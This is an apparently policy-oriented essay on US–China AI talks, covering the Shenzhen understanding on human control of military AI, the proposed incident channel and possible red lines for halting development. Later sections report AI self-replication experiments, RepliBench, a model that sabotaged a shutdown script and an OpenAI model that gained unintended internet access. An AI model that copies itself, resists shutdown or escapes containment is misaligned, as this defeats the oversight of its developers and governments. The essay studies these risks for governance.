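Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions European worries that Washington might annex Greenland, as well as older disputes over Ukraine and the regulation of technology companies. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did. None of these explanations came from the American or Chinese government.

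### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Bessent said on CNBC the next day that they had agreed military AI decisions should involve humans, and he called this one of the trip's major achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He used the administration's term for AI, "super intelligence" or SI.

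Bessent worded the promise in several ways, some stricter than others. He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", which would cover a drone choosing a single target. He then said that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, and later that no major operation should begin without a human involved. The last version would allow a general to order an attack and leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets.

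"Involved" is just as vague, since it covers both an officer who has ten seconds to approve each target on a long list and one who spends an hour checking the evidence for a single strike.

The Chinese account of the meeting is more general. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says Xi called for the two countries to guard against the risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. Neither this report nor the longer Chinese-language version mentions military decisions, though the latter adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on super intelligence, farm products and energy. Xi's statement in Shenzhen was not a new concession, since he had also called for human control of AI in September at the White House, according to Xinhua's Chinese report of those talks.

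The leaders and Vladimir Putin did issue a written declaration that day. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text, which covers UN reform, oil supplies, international courts and nuclear war. The three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but the declaration does not mention AI.

Trump's description was vaguer than Bessent's. He told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimum guardrails on AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). More than a week later, neither government had explained how the military promise would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

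The public evidence for the understanding comes mostly from one American official, Bessent, and AsiaOne's report of his interview mentions no written text. China's silence does not show that he was wrong, because governments choose what to include in their accounts of a meeting. Bessent may have been giving a specific meaning to a general statement by Xi, since an AI that must always remain under human control presumably cannot start a war by itself.

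### Why the answers differed

Vagueness may have mattered more than narrow scope in getting the two governments to agree. They accepted the nuclear pledge, which covered one decision, and refused the A Coruña declaration, which covered 20 principles. But they also reached an understanding in Shenzhen that, in Bessent's widest wording, covers every military decision. China endorsed the first REAIM document but neither of its successors, which fits Afina's explanation if the texts became more specific over time. The Shenzhen understanding has no defined terms, so each government can decide for itself what it promised.

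The A Coruña declaration would probably have restricted American military programmes very little. Under Biden, the United States led its own declaration promoting accountability and human oversight in military AI, which 55 countries endorsed, according to Camp and Bachman. The Pentagon's 2023 directive already requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force. The main change between American agreement in Seoul and refusal in A Coruña was the president. Trump had revoked Biden's order on AI safety, and in Paris in February 2025 Vice President JD Vance had warned that too much regulation could paralyse AI development. The American refusal is therefore weak evidence about the military value of AI.

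The disadvantages for China are harder to judge, because it reveals less about its programmes. Its military keeps information about oversight secret and might not have welcomed even an optional exchange of it. But the exception for national security would have let China withhold whatever it liked.

Brekelmans' prisoner's dilemma does not explain these events well. An army gains little by breaking a promise to test its weapons and train its soldiers, since untested weapons are as likely to fail its own troops as to surprise the enemy. It might gain a lot by breaking a promise to keep humans in control, because a machine can react faster than an officer. If fear of being outdone had been decisive, the United States and China should have found the principles on testing and training easier to accept than the promise of human control in Shenzhen.

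The other parties to each agreement also mattered. In A Coruña, the two countries would have accepted rules promoted by smaller powers, alongside dozens of governments whose armies they do not fear. In 2024 and in Shenzhen, each received a promise from the rival that worried it most. A United Nations vote on nearly the same subject as the 2024 pledge shows the same contrast. In 2025, a year after Biden and Xi made that pledge, the General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. According to RSIS, every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained. RSIS thinks such states do not want anyone to set conditions on their arsenals. The comparison is only suggestive, because the resolution may have asked for more than the pledge did and a new American president had taken office.

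Politics unrelated to AI worked against the United States in A Coruña and in its favour in Shenzhen. Transatlantic relations were bad in February. In November, Trump and Xi were eager to show that they got on. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes them holding hands and hugging briefly. They made little progress on chips or export controls, but they could announce a promise to keep people in charge of war because it required no legislation or change in trade policy.

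### Whether the promises were cheap

Both promises would mean little if neither government had wanted to hand such decisions to AI anyway, which is a reasonable suspicion for nuclear weapons. A leader who let software launch missiles would give up the greatest power of the office, and missile submarines make a very fast decision less necessary.

But a promise can be useful even if it requires little sacrifice. American officials cannot see inside China's nuclear command, and in a crisis they might fear that a machine was about to launch missiles. If they believe the promise, they have one less reason to strike first. The UN vote also suggests that nuclear powers see some disadvantage in making formal commitments on this subject, even ones they might keep anyway.

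The suspicion is less convincing for conventional war. If an enemy jams the radio link between a drone and its operator, the drone is useless unless it can act alone. Defending a ship against many missiles at once may leave no time for a person to approve each shot. China's army, whose official media complain about indecisive officers, may be tempted to let software decide, but the Communist Party's insistence on controlling the army is a reason not to.

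The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic is the best evidence that agreeing to human control could be a major concession. The department blacklisted the company rather than accept a contractual ban on lethal autonomous warfare, even though it said it did not want to wage such warfare. It would be odd if Trump had promised Xi in November what Pete Hegseth would not promise an American company in February. On the narrow reading of Bessent's words, Trump did not, because the Pentagon could still use autonomous weapons in any operation that a person had started. That reading requires the United States to give up almost nothing. The broad reading, which covers every military decision, could force both armies to change weapons they are building.

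The military disadvantage of keeping a promise of human control may also grow. Officers now have good reason to distrust AI with the decision to begin a major operation. But if AI came to make such decisions better and faster than generals, an army that kept the promise would be at a disadvantage against one that had broken it. The neighbours of Russia that left the mine treaty had also joined when they thought they could do without mines. This is a reason to make such promises early and in writing, although a written treaty did not keep those countries from leaving.

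### Why a rule on use is easier to accept than a halt

Like the 2015 pledge on hacking, the Shenzhen understanding restricts use and does not halt development. Both countries could train far stronger models and use them to draft every war plan, as long as a person approved each major operation. Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead and that the promise had nothing to do with competition.

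Trump took the same position. On November 20 he said the two countries could build safeguards together, but also that "Whoever wins SI wins," according to Shen and Wang's *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), an article in China's state-owned Global Times. In Shenzhen he had warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Cui Fan, a Chinese economist whom Shen and Wang interviewed, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly and keep its technological advantage. A rule on how militaries use AI allows both, while a halt to development would make the American lead much harder to extend.

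Cheating on a rule about use is also less dangerous to the victim than cheating on a halt to development. If the United States learned that Chinese systems were launching attacks without human approval, it could give its own systems the same permission within hours, provided it had already built and tested them, which the rule allows. In Gan's example of a pause on development, a country needs at least 6.9 months to respond to a breakout. Without inspectors, rivals can therefore accept a promise about use more safely than a halt. The exception is a first violation so destructive that the victim cannot respond.

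The same speed makes the rule fragile. An army can switch off human approval on the first day of a war and switch it on again before anyone investigates. A mistake could also look like a violation. If an American drone sank a Chinese ship because of a software error, Beijing could not know whether an officer had ordered it. A similar mistake, the accidental bombing of London in 1940, helped to end restraint in bombing cities.

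Human approval also addresses only some of the dangers that have led researchers to propose a halt. It could stop a faulty system from starting a war, but it would not stop a model from helping a cult make a pathogen or from copying itself beyond its developer's control, because neither depends on military approval. Even in military planning it may not help much, because a commander who relies on AI for the intelligence, the options and the estimate of enemy losses has little basis for rejecting the plan it recommends.

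The Shenzhen promise could still help prepare for stricter agreements. To make it precise, officials would have to define a major operation and decide how much time and information a person needs to be properly involved. This would give them practice in writing shared definitions for AI, which any trigger would require. They might also agree to keep records of who approved an attack, so that a government could prove after an accident that it had kept its promise. The two leaders agreed in September to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and such explanations could be sent through it. Trump and Xi have also agreed to draw up an action plan for relations between their countries and are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, which gives them chances to put the promise in writing.

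Declarations have sometimes come before real limits. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared in 1985 that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, two years before they signed the INF Treaty. But Russia repeated those words with the other permanent members of the Security Council in January 2022 and suspended New START about a year later.

The INF Treaty also depended on inspectors at factory gates, and a promise about command decisions gives the United States and China no practice at inspection. They can keep that promise without opening their data centres to inspectors, so they will not learn from it whether a rival's inspectors could check a training run without discovering military secrets.

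## Loss of control and misuse by others: the US–China AI dialogue

On September 25, 2026, the White House announced that the United States and China would hold talks on AI and open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Neither government has explained what counts as an incident. Two obvious candidates are a model escaping its developer's control and criminals or terrorists using a model. No army wants either, so of all the dangers in this debate, these seem the most likely to produce a trigger for halting development that military value would not block.

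### From Beijing to Washington

The US and Chinese governments held official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024. Chow reports that they agreed on a new round when Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, welcomed the visit for bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for strategic dialogue. The specialists in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from Stanford University's DigiChina, thought the promise of the new channels was uncertain.

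American officials continued to describe China itself as the main danger. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

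Less than two weeks later, Bessent proposed the incident channel. He met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20 to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the proposal and that Beijing did not immediately respond. China's commerce ministry later called this the first AI dialogue and said it was part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

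The trade consultations were a convenient place to begin because they were already in their eighth round and the two delegations knew each other. But officials who mostly negotiate tariffs cannot decide what a military will disclose about its AI models.

### Two texts

After the summit, each government published its own account of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts.

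| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The wording is so similar that officials probably negotiated it line by line. The White House added that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the English version of the Chinese text still uses "AI".

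The texts leave out the more important details. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The governments also have not said who would staff it or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

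Military systems may not clearly belong under either the AI channel or a separate military one. At the same summit, the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). If a Chinese military model began attacking computers that nobody had told it to attack, Beijing could report it through the AI channel, through the military one, or not at all.

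### The November session

As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that officials held the session planned for November. On November 10 Bessent said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". A week later, two days before Trump and Xi met, EconoTimes still described the talks as upcoming.

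After the meeting, Bessent reported the understanding on human control of military decisions, but AsiaOne's account of his interview does not mention a session of the dialogue. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as a session, in which case the Shenzhen understanding is the dialogue's main known result. Neither government has published a shared test or a date for opening the channel.

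A missed month would not mean much by itself. In late September, a Chinese spokesperson said Beijing wanted to continue the dialogue, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). But an emergency channel is useful only if it is staffed, and so far there is no public evidence that this one is.

### The dangers each government names

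Chinese officials have been more explicit than American ones about the risk of losing control of AI. The first edition of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from 2024, warned that future systems might acquire outside resources, copy themselves, seek power and try to take control from people. Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. Both editions are non-binding guidance.

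The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has no comparable warning about machines seizing control, and warns mostly about people misusing AI. It acknowledges that nobody understands well how frontier models work inside, but treats this largely as a practical problem, because an unpredictable model is hard to use in defence. This concern is narrower than Beijing's, but it also gives the Pentagon a reason to reject models that it cannot rely on.

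The two governments' concerns overlap most clearly on misuse by small groups. Both have warned that AI could help terrorists make biological weapons, and in May Bessent spoke of keeping models away from nonstate actors. But each government also sees the other country's models as a hazard. In the interview in which he praised the Shenzhen understanding, Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne. China's minister of state security had named two American models in his warning about hacking. Talks about criminal misuse could therefore easily turn into a dispute over which country's models the criminals use.

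### What the fears have cost

Official warnings are cheap, and a government that wanted to slow its rival might exaggerate its fears. Actions that cost something are better evidence.

Trump's public remarks suggest he would not accept any sacrifice. He told reporters in September that "Whoever wins with AI wins" and played down the need to slow development, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). At the White House summit, Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted them, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed strict rules but conceded that the risks needed careful management, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026).

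The US government's most expensive action on AI risk was its June export order against Anthropic's strongest models, which restricted their use but not the training of better ones. Since 2023 China has made developers register public chatbots before release, though the tests for registration mostly cover banned content. Neither government is known to have stopped a training run because it feared losing control of the resulting model.

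Companies have gone further. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a slowdown as a precaution, and OpenAI's Sam Altman also cut back development, writing that no amount of competitive pressure "should justify recklessness". Amodei warned at the same time that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. These decisions are better evidence of fear than a communiqué, because a company that slows down may lose customers. But they don't show that Washington shares the fear, and Beijing could see them only as a chance to catch up.

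American voters would probably accept more caution than Trump has offered. In a Gallup survey of more than 3,000 adults in spring 2025, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that autumn by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, 64 percent opposed developing superhuman AI until it was proved safe and controllable, or opposed it altogether. But this general support for caution may not extend to a halt that China might break.

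The Chinese public seems less worried. In a 2024 Ipsos survey of 23,685 people in 32 countries, 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Ipsos cautions that its Chinese sample is more urban and educated than the country's population. All these surveys predate the models of 2026.

### A danger with little military value

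A model that might attack the wrong network or fail to stop when ordered is no use to a military. This makes loss of control an attractive trigger for a halt in development, because a state that renounces such a model gives up nothing it wanted, and its rival could gain little by secretly keeping one.

Scientists from both countries have agreed on limits based on this idea. In March 2024 a group that included Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China, both winners of computing's Turing Award, met in Beijing and proposed five red lines. No AI system should:

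- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its ability to cross the other lines

The group's meetings are called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At a later meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, participants warned that some systems already had the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' safety efforts. They asked governments to set red lines that outsiders could verify.

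The rule on copying prohibits it only without human approval, so an army could allow it by having an officer approve. A military might well want a program that spreads through an enemy's computers, as long as it spread only there. In 2017 Russian military intelligence released a self-spreading program, NotPetya, against Ukraine. It crippled companies around the world, including the Danish shipping line Maersk, and also hit Rosneft, Russia's own state oil company. NotPetya was not an AI model, but it shows that a state may use a self-replicating weapon despite the danger to itself. Self-replication therefore has some military value, unless its owner cannot stop it, in which case it has almost none.

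That distinction is hard to write into a trigger. A trigger based on the *ability* to replicate will catch any model that is good at managing servers, because copying a large file and renting a computer to run it are ordinary work for a software agent. One based on replication *without permission* will catch only models that have already escaped or tried to.

### Whether the evidence would persuade anyone

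Chinese researchers have produced some of the best-known evidence on AI self-replication. In the December 2024 paper *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai, Fan and Yang of Fudan University gave two openly available models control of the computer they ran on and told each to copy itself. Meta's Llama model produced a separate, working copy in five of ten trials, and Alibaba's Qwen in nine.

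The experiment supports a weaker claim than the paper's title suggests. It shows that copying is technically easy on a machine with no defences against it. It does not show a loss of control, because the models did what their instructions required.

In April 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute published *RepliBench*, which separately tests the abilities a model would need to survive on its own: obtaining its own files, paying for computing power, installing itself on the new computers and continuing to run after people try to remove it. The best model then available, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent on 15 of 20 families of tasks when given ten attempts at each task. It could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread themselves, but it struggled to pass the identity checks that some cloud companies require and to set up copies that would last.

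Today's models are far stronger than that one. If a treaty used a test of this kind to trigger a halt, the parties' models might already exceed the threshold. The parties would then have to halt at once or raise it, and a government that wanted to continue development would argue for raising it.

Tests of disobedience leave even more room for argument. In May 2025 the American group Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Two researchers at Google DeepMind then repeated the experiment with a clearer prompt stating that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task, and the sabotage disappeared. They concluded that the model had been confused by conflicting instructions and was not trying to save itself. Both groups reported honestly and could test the model themselves, whereas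 American and Chinese officials would be arguing about a model that only one side could examine.

### Confidence, false alarms and silence

Even clear proof that one country had lost control of a model might not worry the other. The accident at Chernobyl in 1986 did not persuade Western governments to give up nuclear power, because they blamed the Soviet design. The United States did act on a similar reactor of its own. In January 1987 it shut down the N Reactor in Washington State, which made plutonium for nuclear weapons and used graphite, as the Chernobyl reactor did. It never restarted the reactor, but it already had plenty of plutonium. American and Chinese developers use broadly similar methods, so a loss of control in one country ought to alarm the other, but officials who trust their own engineers could still point to some difference and dismiss the incident.

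A warning might also be mistaken or dishonest. Suppose Beijing reported that a Chinese model had escaped and urged both countries to stop training while investigators found out why. Washington would have to consider whether the warning was genuine, a mistake, or an attempt by a country about seven months behind to make the leader wait. To check, American officials would need to examine the model and its laboratory's records, which Beijing would be reluctant to allow.

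The opposite problem, unreported escapes, may be more serious. If an escape obliged both countries to halt, the laboratory where it happened and its government would both have a strong reason to hide it. They would have less reason to lie if the channel carried no duty to halt. Negotiators who later added that duty could therefore lose some of the honest reports they needed to decide when to halt.

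In Gan's game, only a strong fear of catastrophe seems to remove the temptation to cheat. That fear might weaken if an AI escaped and a laboratory contained it within hours.

### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

On September 20, the day Bessent met He Lifeng in New York, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on October 1. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes the changes the company made. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

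It is unclear whether the United States would have reported this through the channel, had it existed. The best reason to do so is that a model can spread across borders over the internet. There is no indication that this model copied itself to servers abroad, but if it had, Chinese engineers might have been the first to find it, provided they knew what to look for.

American officials would also have had reasons to keep quiet. Warning Beijing would have revealed that a leading American laboratory would be idle for days, and perhaps how a model had got past the laboratory's defences. It would also have hinted at what OpenAI's unreleased models could do. Since the company dealt with the problem itself, a strict official could have called it a failed safeguard rather than an incident.

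The answer depends on where the two governments set the threshold. They could require a report whenever a model gains access that its developer did not intend, which would include OpenAI's case and perhaps many trivial ones. Or they could require one only after a copy of the model has left the developer's machines or kept running despite an attempt to shut it down. Those reports would concern real emergencies but might come too late.

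The choice would matter far more for a halt agreement. OpenAI stopped for eleven days, found a remedy, and decided for itself that the remedy was good enough to resume work. Under a treaty with a low threshold, the same event could have stopped every frontier developer in both countries until their governments agreed that the remedy was good enough. Neither government would be likely to accept the judgement of a company from the other country that it was safe to continue.

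OpenAI seems to want more communication. During its pause, it called on governments and critical infrastructure operators to set up secure channels for sharing security concerns, according to ABC News.

### How much the talks can achieve

The most ambitious proposal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, urges governments to reach an enforceable international agreement on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, signed it in September 2025. With less than a month left before the deadline, governments have not reached an agreement.

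Others think the talks should aim lower. In *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* (Brookings Institution, January 2024), Ryan Hass and Graham Webster argued for concentrating on what the two governments could realistically agree on, and MacCarthy and Schonander take a similar view. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the main thing is for Washington and Beijing to form a habit of talking before they need it. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that bold joint action is very difficult because both also value AI for global competition.

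Even modest cooperation can give a rival something useful. In the 2025 paper *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Ben Bucknall and colleagues considered whether joint work on different kinds of safety research might advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give one side an opportunity to do harm. They found research on verification and on shared protocols the most suitable for cooperation.

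By that standard, the incident channel is a sensible place to start, because it is a protocol and requires neither side to hand over a model. Bessent's plan to exchange methods for testing models is riskier, because a good test is sensitive information. Research on verification would do the most to make a halt possible, but neither government has listed it as a subject for the dialogue.

A Cold War precedent supports the modest approach. In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident or unauthorised act that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war. Eight months later they signed their first limits on missiles. Both agreements came out of the same negotiations, and the limits depended on satellite monitoring and rough parity, so the accident agreement did not bring them about. But it was easier to sign, because each side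 benefited from the other's warnings and gave up no weapons.

China's record with hotlines is less encouraging. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary for political rather than technical reasons. Beijing could also leave calls on an AI hotline unanswered if it thinks that answering would reward American behaviour.

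The sceptics' main argument is that China would sign limits, keep working in secret and use the time to close the gap. When asked in May 2025 whether the United States should ever pause AI, Vice President JD Vance asked what would happen if it paused and China did not, and said Americans might find themselves "enslaved" to Chinese-run AI. China kept its 2015 hacking pledge only in part, which gives the fear of cheating some support.

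Chinese officials can make the same argument in reverse. Trump's speech in Shenzhen against strict AI rules came days after Washington moved to limit Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). A suspicious official in Beijing could conclude that safety talks are another way to keep China in second place.

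Such distrust is a strong reason to reject an unverified halt but a much weaker reason to refuse a warning system. If China concealed an AI system's escape, the United States would be roughly where it is now, without a warning, whereas Chinese cheating on a halt would set American development back by months that could not be recovered. The greater danger of a warning system is that American officials might take silence to mean that nothing had gone wrong in a Chinese laboratory.
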